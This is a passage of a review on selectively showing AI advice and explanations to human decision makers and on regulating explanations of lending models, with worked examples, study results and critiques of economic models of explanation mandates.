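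The value of showing people a model's advice depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how well they would do alone, and whether they would follow good advice and reject bad advice. The model's uncertainty indicates only the first of these.

### Estimating the value

Nobody can judge the same email for the first time both with and without a prediction, so the method compares different people. The first step is to collect decisions on the same cases from one group that sees the prediction and another that doesn't. The method also requires knowing the correct answers.

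The second step is to train models that estimate both groups' error rates from the features of a case. Giacchetta and colleagues do this separately for each possible true answer. Suppose an email has a 70% chance of being fraudulent. Without a prediction, people miss 30% of similar frauds and wrongly flag 10% of similar genuine emails, so their expected error is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10, or 24%. With a prediction, they miss 20% of the frauds but wrongly flag 30% of the genuine emails, so their expected error is 23%. The value of showing the prediction is just 1 percentage point, because people miss fewer frauds but wrongly flag more genuine emails.

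The third step is to set the threshold on cases the models haven't seen, so that the rule stays within its budget. The last step is to check the rule's accuracy on another set of new cases.

The estimates are sound only under certain assumptions:

- Chance, or something as good as chance once we know the features of the case, determined who saw the information.
- Every kind of case appears both with and without it.
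- "Showing the information" means the same thing throughout.
- What a person does on one case depends only on what she sees for that case.
- Both groups resemble the people who will use the system.

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful in practice, because data from people who always or never saw advice can't show how people react when they know the system shows advice only in selected cases.

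Even when the assumptions hold, estimation error can make the rule worse than showing nothing. The rule picks the cases with the highest estimates, and some of those will be high by mistake. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the increase in error compared with silence is at most

ε√b − λb

where b is the share of cases in which the rule discloses, ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated values, and λ is the threshold. If the rule discloses in 25% of cases, its estimates are typically off by 10 points and its threshold is zero, it could add up to 5 points of error. A threshold of 8 points would lower that limit to 3. To guarantee no harm at that threshold, the estimates would have to be within about 4 points, which is demanding when many true values are no larger than that.

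### Emails and noisy images

The email data came from an experiment in which 300 people each judged 20 emails, with or without a model's verdict of "fraudulent" or "legitimate". For the second task, people sorted 1,200 blurred images into 16 categories, either unaided or with a short list of likely labels. Giacchetta and colleagues applied their rule to decisions people had already made about emails and images held back from training.

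| Task | Accuracy with nothing shown | Accuracy with everything shown | Learned rule at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.79 | 0.76 | About 0.81, with a 30% budget |
| Images | 0.77 | 0.85 | About 0.86, with a 90% budget |

On average, the predictions made people worse at judging emails, but the learned rule, which showed only some of them, still did better than showing none. The uncertainty rule never did better than showing none, and its accuracy on emails fell steadily as the budget grew because it could not identify which predictions would do harm. On images, where the predictions usually helped, it matched the learned rule once the budget reached 80%.

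These gains are small and fragile. The test used 200 emails and 241 images, so a 2-point gain on emails is four emails, and a 1-point gain on images is two or three images. The published confidence intervals cover only the randomness in training the models, not the choice of test cases. The gains are also from the best of nine budgets, picked after seeing the results. With budgets of 70% or more, the learned rule did slightly worse on emails than showing nothing, which the bound allows. The firmer result is that on images the rule matched full disclosure while withholding the labels about 30% of the time.

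The two image groups also came from separate studies, so people were not randomly assigned to them. Giacchetta and colleagues offer a sensible check on whether the groups were comparable. Some people in the assisted group saw a list of all 16 labels, which gave them no help, and they got 77.1% right, compared with 76.5% for the unaided group on the same images.

The rule also handles lists like that poorly. When the researchers lengthened the lists to contain the right label 99% of the time instead of 95%, about a third of the images came with all 16 labels, and no rule beat showing every list. With an unlimited budget, the learned rule displayed 77 of the 85 useless lists in the test set. It bases its choice on the image and not the list, which makes sense when the information would come from an expensive medical test that nobody has ordered yet. When software has already produced its advice,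 the rule could use that advice too, and here counting the labels would have been enough to identify the useless lists.

### Automatic advice and advice on request

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies in which 545 people each judged 20 emails or 20 images. Half of them chose when to request help, up to 6 or 14 times, while the learned rule determined when the other half received it.

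| Task | Who chose | Accuracy | Advice followed | Times advice appeared (limit of 6) | Times advice appeared (limit of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | The person | 0.77 | 93% | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Images | The learned rule | 0.80 | 91% | 6 | 14 |
| Emails | The person | 0.83 | 96% | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Emails | The learned rule | 0.82 | 85% | 5 | 9 |

The learned rule beat self-selection on images, but on emails the difference could easily be due to chance. The image result doesn't show that the rule chose better cases. The rule gave people far more help than they requested when choosing for themselves, on a task where help was usually useful, and the studies had no group that received the same amount of help at random. Participants also had a reason to request less help, because the researchers had told them that ties for the £5 bonus would go to whoever had made fewer requests.

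People often requested advice on different cases from those the rule would have picked. With the lower limit, the rule would also have picked 31% of the emails on which they requested advice, compared with 25% if they had made requests at random. For images, the figures were 40% and 30%. If the rule's estimates are roughly right, people are only slightly better than chance at knowing when advice will help them.

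Any rule that provides explanations on request would lead to few explanations, and not necessarily where they are most useful. Some people would hardly ever ask for one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* that people with a low "need for cognition", meaning they don't much enjoy effortful thinking, were unlikely to request advice offered on demand.

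People followed automatic advice on emails less often than advice they had requested. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value what they choose more than what they are given. A simpler explanation is that people who request help are mostly unsure, which makes them readier to follow advice than people who have already made up their minds. The studies can't distinguish between these explanations. Following advice less often isn't always worse. When the email advice was wrong, people who hadn't asked for it seemed to resist it better, though there were too few such cases to be confident.

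Automating the cases where the rule showed the model's answer, by using that answer in place of the person's, would have raised accuracy on emails from 0.82 to 0.85.

The wording on the screen could also matter. When the rule withheld advice, participants read that the AI system had determined that "assistance is not required for this email". They could take that to mean the email was easy, when the rule may have withheld the prediction because it would mislead them. By contrast, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a personal finance experiment in which the instructions present every recommendation as "high-value input" and the screen reads "No advice available" when no recommendation is shown. Instructions like these may themselves make people follow the advice more.

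### Earlier ways of adapting advice

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 members of the public estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. In the main version, each person made an estimate first, and the system showed an algorithm's estimate only if a model trained on data from earlier participants predicted that it would be more accurate than the person's. The system showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases. On a score where 1 is perfect, people averaged 0.781 with this selective advice, 0.770 when they always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own, and 0.755 when the advice was shown at random. The algorithm alone scored 0.801.

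Even when the AI is likely to be more accurate than the person, showing its advice does not help if people ignore it on that kind of case. Noti and Chen also found that people who happened to receive advice less often followed it more, which they call a scarcity effect. An estimate of the value of showing advice can go out of date as soon as an organisation uses it to decide when to show advice, because changing how often people see advice can change how often they follow it.

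In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built a separate model of each user. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The system inferred each participant's rules of thumb from a sample of her decisions, let her correct them, and used them to estimate how likely she was to be right on a new case. It then compared that estimate with the AI's confidence and encouraged her to rely on her own judgment or the AI's, whichever had the higher figure. Accuracy was 75% to 77% in three versions of this design, compared with 72% when people saw only the AI's confidence, but only the most accurate version was clearly better. That version asked people to answer first whenever the system estimated that they were more likely than the AI to be right. In another version, which showed participants both estimates, about a quarter of them doubted that the system could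 measure their ability, and a few lost confidence when their own figure was low.

Buçinca and colleagues address explanations most directly. While people picked exercise plans for fictional clients, their system chose whether to give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both only on request. In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the policy trained for accuracy did better than always showing a recommendation and explanation. But they told the system whether the AI was right, as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty. The policy could then largely withhold help when the AI was wrong, much like the unattainable first-best rule in Khanna and colleagues' comparison, so the gain from a real system should be smaller.

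They also trained a policy to improve people's skills. For people with a low need for cognition, it often showed the explanation alone, so that they had to work out the answer. These people learned more under it than under the accuracy policy in the first experiment, but not in the second. Explanations alone also led to more over-reliance than the other kinds of help, so hiding the recommendation doesn't protect people from a misleading explanation. The system never showed a recommendation without its explanation, so we can't tell from these experiments what the explanation added.

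*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts with no information about a user. As she works, it tries different kinds of support, records her mistakes, and increasingly picks whatever has worked for her on similar cases. In a study of 80 people, the system clearly helped on an image task designed so that each kind of support failed on different animals. On general knowledge questions, it did no better than always showing a language model's answer, because most people did better with the answer on every topic. Each user made 60 to 100 decisions and found out immediately whether each one was right, which doctors often can't do.

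Another possibility is to leave the advice on the screen and make it easier for people to learn when to follow it. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study yes-or-no decisions in which a person combines her own confidence with the AI's. If her confidence has 5 levels and the AI's has 20, she may have to learn the best decision for 100 combinations. But if a "yes" never becomes less likely to be correct as either confidence rises, she only has to learn how confident the AI must be for her to say "yes" at each of her own 5 levels. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that an algorithm learns faster in this case, but their proof doesn't cover people at work.

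### What adoption would require

To learn when to show explanations, a hospital would need decisions from doctors who saw only a recommendation and from others who also saw the reasons. It would need many more decisions than a study of the advice itself would. When the AI corrected students in Wuhan, the explanation added only about a fifth as much accuracy as the advice did, and measuring an effect that small with the same relative precision takes roughly 20 times as many decisions. The hospital would also need to know which decisions were correct, which is easier to establish for a shadow on a scan than for a choice between two reasonable drugs.

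The data would go out of date quickly. A new model makes different mistakes and writes different explanations, and doctors may trust a model more or less after using it for a year. The hospital could keep choosing the display at random in a small share of cases, perhaps 5%, to check whether its estimates still hold. Doctors would then sometimes see the screen expected to be worse, so this would need the same kind of ethical approval as a trial.

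Rules that adapt to each user also require records of that user's skill. The systems described above tracked people's past accuracy, inferred their rules of thumb or tested their personality. In a hospital, such a record is in effect a running estimate of how often a doctor is wrong. A manager might want it when deciding on a promotion, or a patient's lawyer after a bad outcome. Doctors who know this have a reason to avoid difficult cases or to follow the AI to protect themselves from blame, which would make the data unreliable. At the least, a hospital would have to limit who can see the records and how long it keeps them, and let doctors correct them.

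Giacchetta and colleagues' rule avoids most of this because it uses the average effect on all users, without keeping a profile of each person. But an average can hide opposite effects. If an explanation helps half the doctors by 10 points and harms the other half by 6, the rule shows it to everyone, for an average gain of 2 points. A personal rule would show it only to the doctors it helps, for an average gain of 5. The staff should have a say in whether the extra 3 points justify monitoring them.

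Training a rule only to reduce total error leaves out fairness to the people affected, because a rule that improves average accuracy can also change who bears the mistakes. In Noti and Chen's experiment, selective advice led people to rate 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high-risk, down from 38% when they always saw the algorithm's estimate. But they also rated 51% of those who went on to break the terms as low-risk, up from 42%. Errors were harsher on Black defendants under every policy. By the researchers' measure, this gap was slightly smaller with selective advice than with constant advice, but larger than with no advice.

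A regulator can read a rule such as "show the explanation above 80% confidence", but can't read a trained network in the same way. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field, counts nine systems that learn when or how to intervene and six that use fixed rules or thresholds. It finds that almost none of the work addresses what a learned policy is allowed to do, and to whom. An organisation could partly address this gap by logging what each user saw. Without such a log, a borrower who contests a refusal couldn't establish whether the loan officer saw the AI's reasons or only its score.

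## Lending models: explanations aimed at the regulator's concern

The doctors, students and loan specialists in the experiments described so far used AI output to decide individual cases. A financial regulator has to judge whether a lender's model treats borrowers as a whole acceptably, even if the model is too complex for her to follow. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) find in *Unpacking the Black Box* that requiring the lender to provide a short description of a complex model can serve her better than banning complex models, especially if the description focuses on the harm she is concerned about.

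They use "explanation" to mean a description of how a model scores all applicants, which is closer to documentation than to the reasons a lender sends to someone it has refused.

### Three ways to regulate a lender's model

In their theory, the lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator values accuracy too, but she has a second goal, such as a smaller gap between the average scores of minority applicants and everyone else. She can take in only a few numbers about the lender's model.

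The regulator could allow only simple models, which combine a few variables in a plain formula. She can read the whole formula, so she can dictate it.

The regulator could instead allow any model and demand a general-purpose explanation. The lender runs a linear regression of its model's scores on the few variables that best summarise the model's behaviour, which estimates how many points each variable adds or removes on average. The regulator sets the values that the regression must produce, and the lender is free to choose everything the regression doesn't capture.

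A targeted explanation works the same way but uses the variables that best capture the disagreement between the regulator and the lender. If the regulator is worried about a racial gap, those are the variables that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority. If she knows each applicant's group, she needs only the average score for each group.

### How an accurate summary can miss the harm

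Suppose half of all applicants have paid late, a fifth have a short credit history, and a quarter belong to a minority. Late payments are equally common in every group, but half of minority applicants have short histories, compared with a tenth of the others. Model A is the lender's most accurate model and takes off 15 points for a short history. The regulator would prefer model B, which takes off 5.

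| Applicants | Share | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, long history | 40% | 95 | 93 |
| No late payments, short history | 10% | 80 | 88 |
| Late payments, long history | 40% | 75 | 73 |
| Late payments, short history | 10% | 60 | 68 |
| *Average without late payments* | 50% | 92 | 92 |
| *Average with late payments* | 50% | 72 | 72 |
| *Average with a long history* | 80% | 85 | 83 |
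| *Average with a short history* | 20% | 70 | 78 |
| *Gap between minority and other applicants* | | 6 | 2 |

If the regulator can see the scores split by only one variable, a general-purpose explanation will split them by late payments, which account for 74% of the variation in model A's scores. The average scores are then 92 and 72 under both models, so she can't tell the models apart, even though the gap between groups is three times as large under model A.

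Credit history accounts for only 26% of the variation, but splitting the scores by credit history immediately shows the difference. The regulator can require averages of 83 and 78, and model B is the most accurate model that meets this requirement.

### When simple models are the better choice

In this example, the regulator would be better off banning complex models than relying on the general-purpose explanation. A simple model that uses only late payments gives everyone either 92 or 72. Its average squared difference from model B is 4, compared with 16 for model A, which the lender would use under the general-purpose explanation. With the targeted explanation, the difference is zero.

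If the regulator wanted to take off 10 points for a short history instead of 5, the first two figures would swap, and even the general-purpose explanation would beat the ban. Blattner and colleagues prove the general rule. Complex models with an explanation are better for the regulator when

what the explanation misses of her disagreement with the lender < what a simple model misses of her ideal model.

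Each side is the average squared error left after the best linear fit on the chosen variables. Simple models are therefore better when they lose little accuracy, or when the disagreement is large and too complex for a few variables to capture.

Some differences in aims give no reason to restrict a model's complexity. Suppose a software company tests a diagnostic model on its own sample of patients, and a hospital cares about a different mix. If the same medical history implies the same risk in both groups, one sufficiently flexible model is best for both. A simple model is more accurate for some kinds of patient at the expense of others, and the company and the hospital would want different trade-offs.

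A later paper, *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025), adds practical reasons for restricting models in advance. Inspecting a trained model may cost too much, or the regulator may know too little about the training data to say what a good model would look like. Restrictions also make sense when the regulator objects to the use of a particular variable, though complex models can often reconstruct a forbidden variable from permitted ones.

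### The test on credit card data

Blattner and colleagues tested the three approaches on credit bureau files for about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables and boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, to predict whether each person would avoid default for two years. The simple models and the explanations used five variables each. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses but didn't include it as an input to the models. They trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest, assuming that the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

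| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no regulation | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general-purpose explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |
| Complex, chosen by the regulator | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.108 |

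The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would produce an error of about 0.130.

According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but the results show a reduction of about 3 points, to 1.8 or 1.0 points depending on who chooses the model. Simple models therefore narrow the gap quite well, and their main drawback is lower accuracy.

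Judging by the figures, the regulator would accept about 0.003 more prediction error to narrow the score gap by 1 point. On that basis, the general-purpose explanation gives her a little under three-fifths of what she would gain by choosing the complex model herself, and the targeted explanation gives her about two-thirds. A simple model, even one she chooses, leaves her about as well off as before. Most of the benefit therefore comes from constraining a complex model at all, and targeting the explanation adds a modest amount.

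The two explanations described different things. According to Blattner and colleagues' published list of variables, the general-purpose explanation relied more on past trouble, such as the percentage of accounts on which a person had ever fallen behind. The targeted one added a person's average credit card limit and a measure of recent card repayment habits, which are more informative about access to credit.

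The regulated complex model gives up a good deal of accuracy. Its error of 0.103 is the same as that of a model using only a commercially available credit score. But a linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, close to the 0.093 of the boosted trees. The simple models did badly mainly because they had only five variables, not because they were linear. A regulator with good software might be able to examine a linear formula with hundreds of terms, and the case against simple models would then be much weaker. Blattner and colleagues report similar results with ten and twenty variables, but they don't test an explanation against a linear model that uses all 518.

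The measured gap is also a raw difference between groups, unadjusted for applicants' risk. To close it, the lender has to score some applicants above their predicted chance of repaying, and some of them may take on loans they can't afford. Whether that is worthwhile is a political question. Since the CFPB's rule of July 2026, such a gap alone no longer makes a US lender liable under Regulation B.

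### Fear of a downturn

In a second test, the regulator wanted to avoid excess false positives in a downturn, meaning loans to people who would then default. The researchers added 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently refused and assumed that all of them would default in a downturn and none would in normal times. The regulator cared only about the downturn, while the lender gave it a weight of 20%.

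The general-purpose explanation achieved 81% of the possible reduction in prediction error during the downturn, and the targeted one achieved 84%. Targeting made little difference here because the variables that predict ordinary default also help identify people who would default in a downturn.

The effect on lending was small. With the targeted explanation, the lender approved 63.5% of the people who would default in a downturn, down from 64.8% without regulation. In normal times, it approved 55.8% of eventual defaulters, up from 53.4%.

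Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender and the regulator both prefer a regulated complex model to a simple one. In this test, that holds if the regulator chooses the simple model. But if the lender chooses it, the lender's loss would be 0.123, compared with 0.131 under the targeted explanation, by its own measure, which combines errors in normal times and in a downturn. A lender might therefore welcome a rule that requires simple models if it can choose the model.

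### Inspecting models only when something goes wrong

A regulator also has to decide when to inspect. Gillis and colleagues compare the options with a small example. In a quarter of cases, a lender's data show that a downturn is certain. In the rest, the chance of a downturn is one in three. The lender always prefers risky lending, while the regulator wants conservative lending when a downturn is certain and risky lending otherwise.

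| Rule | Regulator's average payoff | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on risky lending | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after every bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection of every model before use, at cost c | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

Penalising every bad outcome makes the lender conservative even when the evidence justified taking a risk. An inspection can separate bad luck from bad judgement because it reveals what the lender knew when it chose its model. If the regulator inspects only after risky loans go bad, she pays for an inspection in only a quarter of cases, but the threat still makes the lender choose the model she wants.

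This is an outcome-triggered rule, with explanations going to a regulator. It works only if the penalty is heavy enough to deter the lender and the lender has kept its data and the model it used. By the time the regulator investigates, some borrowers have already defaulted. For harms that are hard to undo, inspecting the model before use may be worth the higher cost.

Inspections will not help the regulator, whenever they take place, if the description she receives groups risky and conservative lending together because they are similar overall.

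### How a lender can choose a favourable explanation

The lender in Blattner and colleagues' theory wants only accuracy and doesn't try to mislead anyone. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examine explanations given by a party with something to lose. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may contest it. They consider medical diagnosis mostly cooperative.

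Their concern is with post-hoc explanations, which separate software computes after a model has made its decision. A bank can influence such an explanation in four ways:

- It can pick the explanation method.
- It can adjust the method's settings.
- It can choose the reference data, meaning the people with whom the method compares the applicant.
- It can change the exact shape of the model's boundary between approval and refusal.

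Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, based on 12 facts about her. One method gave great weight to the first fact, while another ranked the ninth highest. Bordt and colleagues argue that no method is uniquely right, because a complex model generally has no single true reason for its decision. A bank can therefore compute several defensible explanations and, without lying, send the one that is hardest to contest. The scoring example under US credit law showed that this is possible even with a much simpler model.

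Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings. Someone without access to the model can't check an explanation properly, and someone with access would learn more by testing the model's decisions directly. This argument is convincing when the explanation is for an applicant, who has to take what the bank sends, but less so when it is for a regulator, who sets the terms. In Blattner and colleagues' scheme, the regulator chooses the variables and the form of the regression. If she also chooses which applicants the bank runs it on, the bank loses three of its four ways to influence the result.

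The bank still controls the shape of the model, so once it knows which variables the regulator checks, it could move an objectionable penalty to a combination of variables that she doesn't check. The best defence is to test decisions as well. Gillis and colleagues describe a form of stress testing in which the regulator runs the model on applicants she chooses. For example, she could submit pairs of files that differ only in length of credit history and compare the scores.

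### Whether a right to withhold gives lenders more room

A rule that lets a lender withhold some explanations gives it a fifth way to influence what others see. For example, a rule might let lenders withhold their lowest-confidence explanations for refusals, though current US law wouldn't allow this. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them mainly because of where they shop. If it must explain every refusal, 10% of its explanations mention shopping. If it withholds the 200 explanations with the lowest confidence, and 80 of the shopping cases are among them, only 20 of the remaining 800 explanations (2.5%) mention shopping.

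A model may well be less sure about people unlike most of those in its training data, so a confidence threshold could remove explanations mainly for unusual applicants, even if the lender doesn't intend this.

But forcing a lender to explain doubtful decisions can mislead applicants. An applicant who gets no explanation at least knows that one is missing, whereas a carefully chosen explanation may satisfy her when it shouldn't. In adversarial settings, requiring an explanation for every decision stops the lender from withholding explanations, but the lender can still choose which reasons to give.

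The case for hiding an explanation therefore depends largely on who it is hidden from. A hospital that hides a persuasive explanation from its own doctors mostly shares their interest in a correct diagnosis, although the software vendor also has commercial motives. A bank that hides its reasons from someone it has refused makes its decision harder to challenge. The evidence that hiding explanations can improve decisions comes from people deciding cases, so it does not support hiding them from the people affected.

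Where a rule does allow withholding, three safeguards would limit the abuse.

**Thresholds fixed in advance.** A lender that chooses the confidence threshold after seeing the cases could set it to hide embarrassing ones. Even if the threshold is fixed at 80%, the lender could change how it calculates confidence to push awkward cases down to 79%. The regulator therefore needs to fix the calculation too, or cap the share of explanations that the lender may withhold. Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it is especially difficult to check that confidence scores are calibrated for refusals, and that alone makes a confidence threshold a poor trigger for explanations.

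For each decision, the lender should log the applicant's data, the model version, the score and its confidence, and whether it showed an explanation. Otherwise, it could compute a more convenient explanation after a complaint, perhaps with an updated model. The lender doesn't need to compute every withheld explanation at the time, because the regulator can produce one later with the original data and model, using her own method. This is cheaper for the lender and harder to manipulate.

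**Access to withheld explanations.** In the example above, 80 of the 200 withheld explanations concern shopping. A regulator who examined 20 of the 200 at random would expect to find 8 about shopping, and would almost certainly find at least one. She should compare withheld cases with explained ones, because looking at either group alone could mislead her. The GDPR's procedure for trade secrets is a useful precedent, since it lets a company withhold material from an applicant only if it gives the material to an authority or a court.

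Access matters most of the three, because even the best threshold gives little protection if nobody can see the withheld cases. A regulator who can sample those cases will usually notice a badly chosen threshold. Sampling still depends on the logs and on the regulator's staff being able to run the models.

### Whether one standard can suit every model

A simple scorecard and a neural network with millions of parameters differ so much that holding both to the same standard of explanation may seem impossible. Rao (2025) gives this doubt a mathematical basis in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces its outputs.

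The central result is that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. If the explanation matched the model on every input, the two would be the same function, with the same shortest program, so the explanation couldn't be simpler.

With 10 yes-or-no facts about an applicant, there are 1,024 possible applicants and 2^1024 possible rules for approving or refusing them. Programs of at most 100 bits can express fewer than 2^101 of those rules, so almost none has an exact explanation that short. Lenders' models aren't random rules, and many will be easier to summarise. But Rao also shows that even for smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with the input, the required complexity can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

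Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Blattner and colleagues' options sacrifice different parts of this combination. Requiring simple models limits capability, and allowing complex models with a short description makes the description less accurate.

This does rule out one kind of uniform standard, a law requiring every model to have a short explanation that matches it almost perfectly. A scorecard would comply easily because it can serve as its own explanation, but many complex models couldn't comply, so the law would in effect ban them.

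The theorem doesn't rule out every uniform standard, because it concerns explanations of a whole model. Rao also proves that an explanation covering only a limited range of inputs can be much simpler. A statement such as "we would have approved you if your income had been €200 higher" can be exactly true of a very complex model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing one number. Lenders' duties to applicants under EU and US law mostly concern individual decisions like this.

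Program length is also only a rough measure of what people can understand. A very short program can produce output that looks random, and a long list of plain rules may be easy to use because an applicant only needs to find the rule that applies to her.

An explanation can be useful without imitating the model closely. In the example with late payments and credit history, the targeted explanation accounted for only 26% of the variation in model A's scores, but it showed the regulator exactly what she needed to correct. She could ask the same question about short credit histories whether the model was a scorecard, a set of boosted trees or a neural network. A standard that specifies the question can therefore apply to every type of model, unlike one that demands a short and faithful copy.

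## Competing firms: mandatory, voluntary and partial explanations

The lenders in those models have no competitors. When firms compete for customers, an explanation rule can also change their prices and the quality of what they sell. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms and concludes that requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. The paper's equations don't fully support that conclusion, but they do suggest that firms might not explain voluntarily because explanations can push prices down.

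### Two firms and their customers

The model has a policy-maker, two firms that sell an AI-based product such as a loan, and many customers, each of whom buys from one of the firms. A customer's benefit from buying is

u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

- V is what the product is worth to her before counting quality, price or explanations.
- q is the product's quality, such as how accurate or fast a lender's decisions are, and θ is how much she cares about it, from 0 to 1.
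- p is the price.
- ξ is the explanation level, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A lender that explains six of the eight factors in a decision has a higher level than one that explains two.
- x is the kind of explanation that suits her case, and e is the kind that the firm's method produces. Both are positions on a line from 0 to 1.
- t is how much a poor match between the two bothers her.

Customers are spread evenly over all values of θ and x. A firm's profit is pd − βq², where d is its share of customers and β measures how expensive quality is. Explaining has no direct cost.

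The firms' explanation methods are fixed from the start. The policy-maker moves first and sets the explanation level ξ to maximise total welfare, which is the firms' profits plus the customers' benefits. A mandatory rule requires both firms to explain at that level, while an optional rule lets each firm choose between that level and no explanation. The firms then choose their quality, and then their prices. Each player anticipates the later moves.

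### How fuller explanations lower prices

Suppose the firms' methods are at opposite ends of the line, both firms must explain at level ξ, and they offer the same quality. Let T = t(1 − ξ), the cost of a poor match that remains after explanation. Firm 1's share of customers is then

1/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/(2T)

When T is large, customers stay with the firm whose explanations suit them, so a price cut attracts few of its rival's customers, but the same cut attracts more as T shrinks. Each firm's best price is halfway between T and its rival's price, so both charge T. An extra unit of quality adds 1/6 to a firm's revenue and 2βq to its costs, so both choose q = 1/(12β). Each firm makes a profit of T/2 − 1/(144β).

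As an example with invented numbers, suppose V is $100, t is 60 and β is 1/120. Each firm's quality is then 10. All amounts are per customer in the whole market.

| Explanation level | Price | Profit of each firm | Customers' average benefit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 | $29.17 | $30.00 | $88.33 |
| 50% | $30 | $14.17 | $67.50 | $95.83 |
| 80% | $12 | $5.17 | $90.00 | $100.33 |
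| 100% | $0 | −$0.83 | $105.00 | $103.33 |

Moving from no explanations to half explanations raises total welfare by $7.50, but customers gain $37.50. The better explanations are worth $7.50 to them, and the other $30 is a price cut that comes out of the firms' profits.

Full explanations remove the only difference between the firms. The price falls to zero, and each firm loses the $0.83 it spent on quality. Mohammadi and colleagues infer that both firms would leave the market, so nobody would benefit. They advise the policy-maker to set the level of explanation slightly below full, at about 97% with these numbers.

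But the firms could respond by offering products of different quality. One could raise its quality to 26.7 and charge $17.78, while the other offers a basic product at $8.89. Two-thirds of customers would buy the better product, and the firms would earn $5.93 and $2.96 respectively. Customers' average benefit would be $97.04 and total welfare $105.93, both higher than at the 80% level.

Mohammadi and colleagues also analyse this kind of market, but they say it can exist only if βt is below 4/(9ξ). With full explanations the limit is 4/9, and βt here is 0.5, which is above the limit. However, the condition seems to apply to the case where only one firm explains. When both firms explain fully, the term containing t drops out of every customer's benefit, so t can't affect which market forms. Under the model's equations, therefore, a full mandate doesn't drive the firms out.

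Customers might still do slightly better with partial explanations. At an explanation level of 90%, their average benefit would be $97.50 if the firms kept offering equal quality at $6, compared with $97.04 under full explanations. Total welfare would be lower, at $101.83 instead of $105.93, so the better rule depends on whether the goal is customer benefit or total welfare. However, the firms probably would not keep offering equal quality at that price, because both would earn more if one sold a better product and the other a cheaper one.

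The high prices at low explanation levels also depend on the strange assumption that customers prefer the firm whose explanation method suits them even when neither firm explains anything. This preference lets the firms charge $60. Customers who get no explanations would more plausibly have no such preference, and explanations would then create a difference between the firms instead of removing one. Mohammadi and colleagues find something similar when the firms use the same method and compete mainly on explanations, but only the higher-quality firm explains. Both firms' profits then rise with the explanation level.

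### Whether firms would explain voluntarily

When explanations are optional, the outcome depends on βt. If βt is small, either quality costs little to provide or customers care little about how well an explanation fits their case, and the firms compete on quality. They earn the same whether both explain or neither does, but a firm that didn't explain while its rival did would lose customers. Both therefore explain, so a mandate changes nothing. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, both firms voluntarily give full explanations when βt is below about 0.17, or about 0.23 if the firms use the same method.

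When βt is large and the firms use different methods, Mohammadi and colleagues predict that the higher-quality firm will explain if the policy-maker sets the explanation level above 1 − 1/(36βt) (94% in the example). This contradicts their own profit formula, which gives a firm that alone provides full explanations a profit of $26.78, less than the $29.17 it earns when neither explains. Its rival would cut its price from $60 to $18.75 to keep some customers, and the explaining firm would have to cut its own to $41.25.

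If one firm gave explanations, customers' average benefit would rise from $30 to about $69, a gain far larger than the firm's loss. In this example, firms explain nothing when explanations are optional, even though explanations are free to provide and customers want them.

Mohammadi and colleagues also consider a simpler version with no policy-maker, in which each firm's quality and price can take only one value apart from zero. They think it suits markets where prices are fairly standard, such as loans with similar interest rates. When the firms use different methods, leaving them unregulated works better than regulating them for some parameter values and worse for others.

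### Why the two versions recommend different rules

That paper is a preprint, and its policy advice differs from that of the published version. In the preprint, mandating explanations generally raises total welfare. In the *Marketing Science* version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025), flexible policies do better than either full transparency or no regulation. Davis's summary from Carnegie Mellon University, *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, describes the best policy as making explanations optional and letting firms offer different levels.

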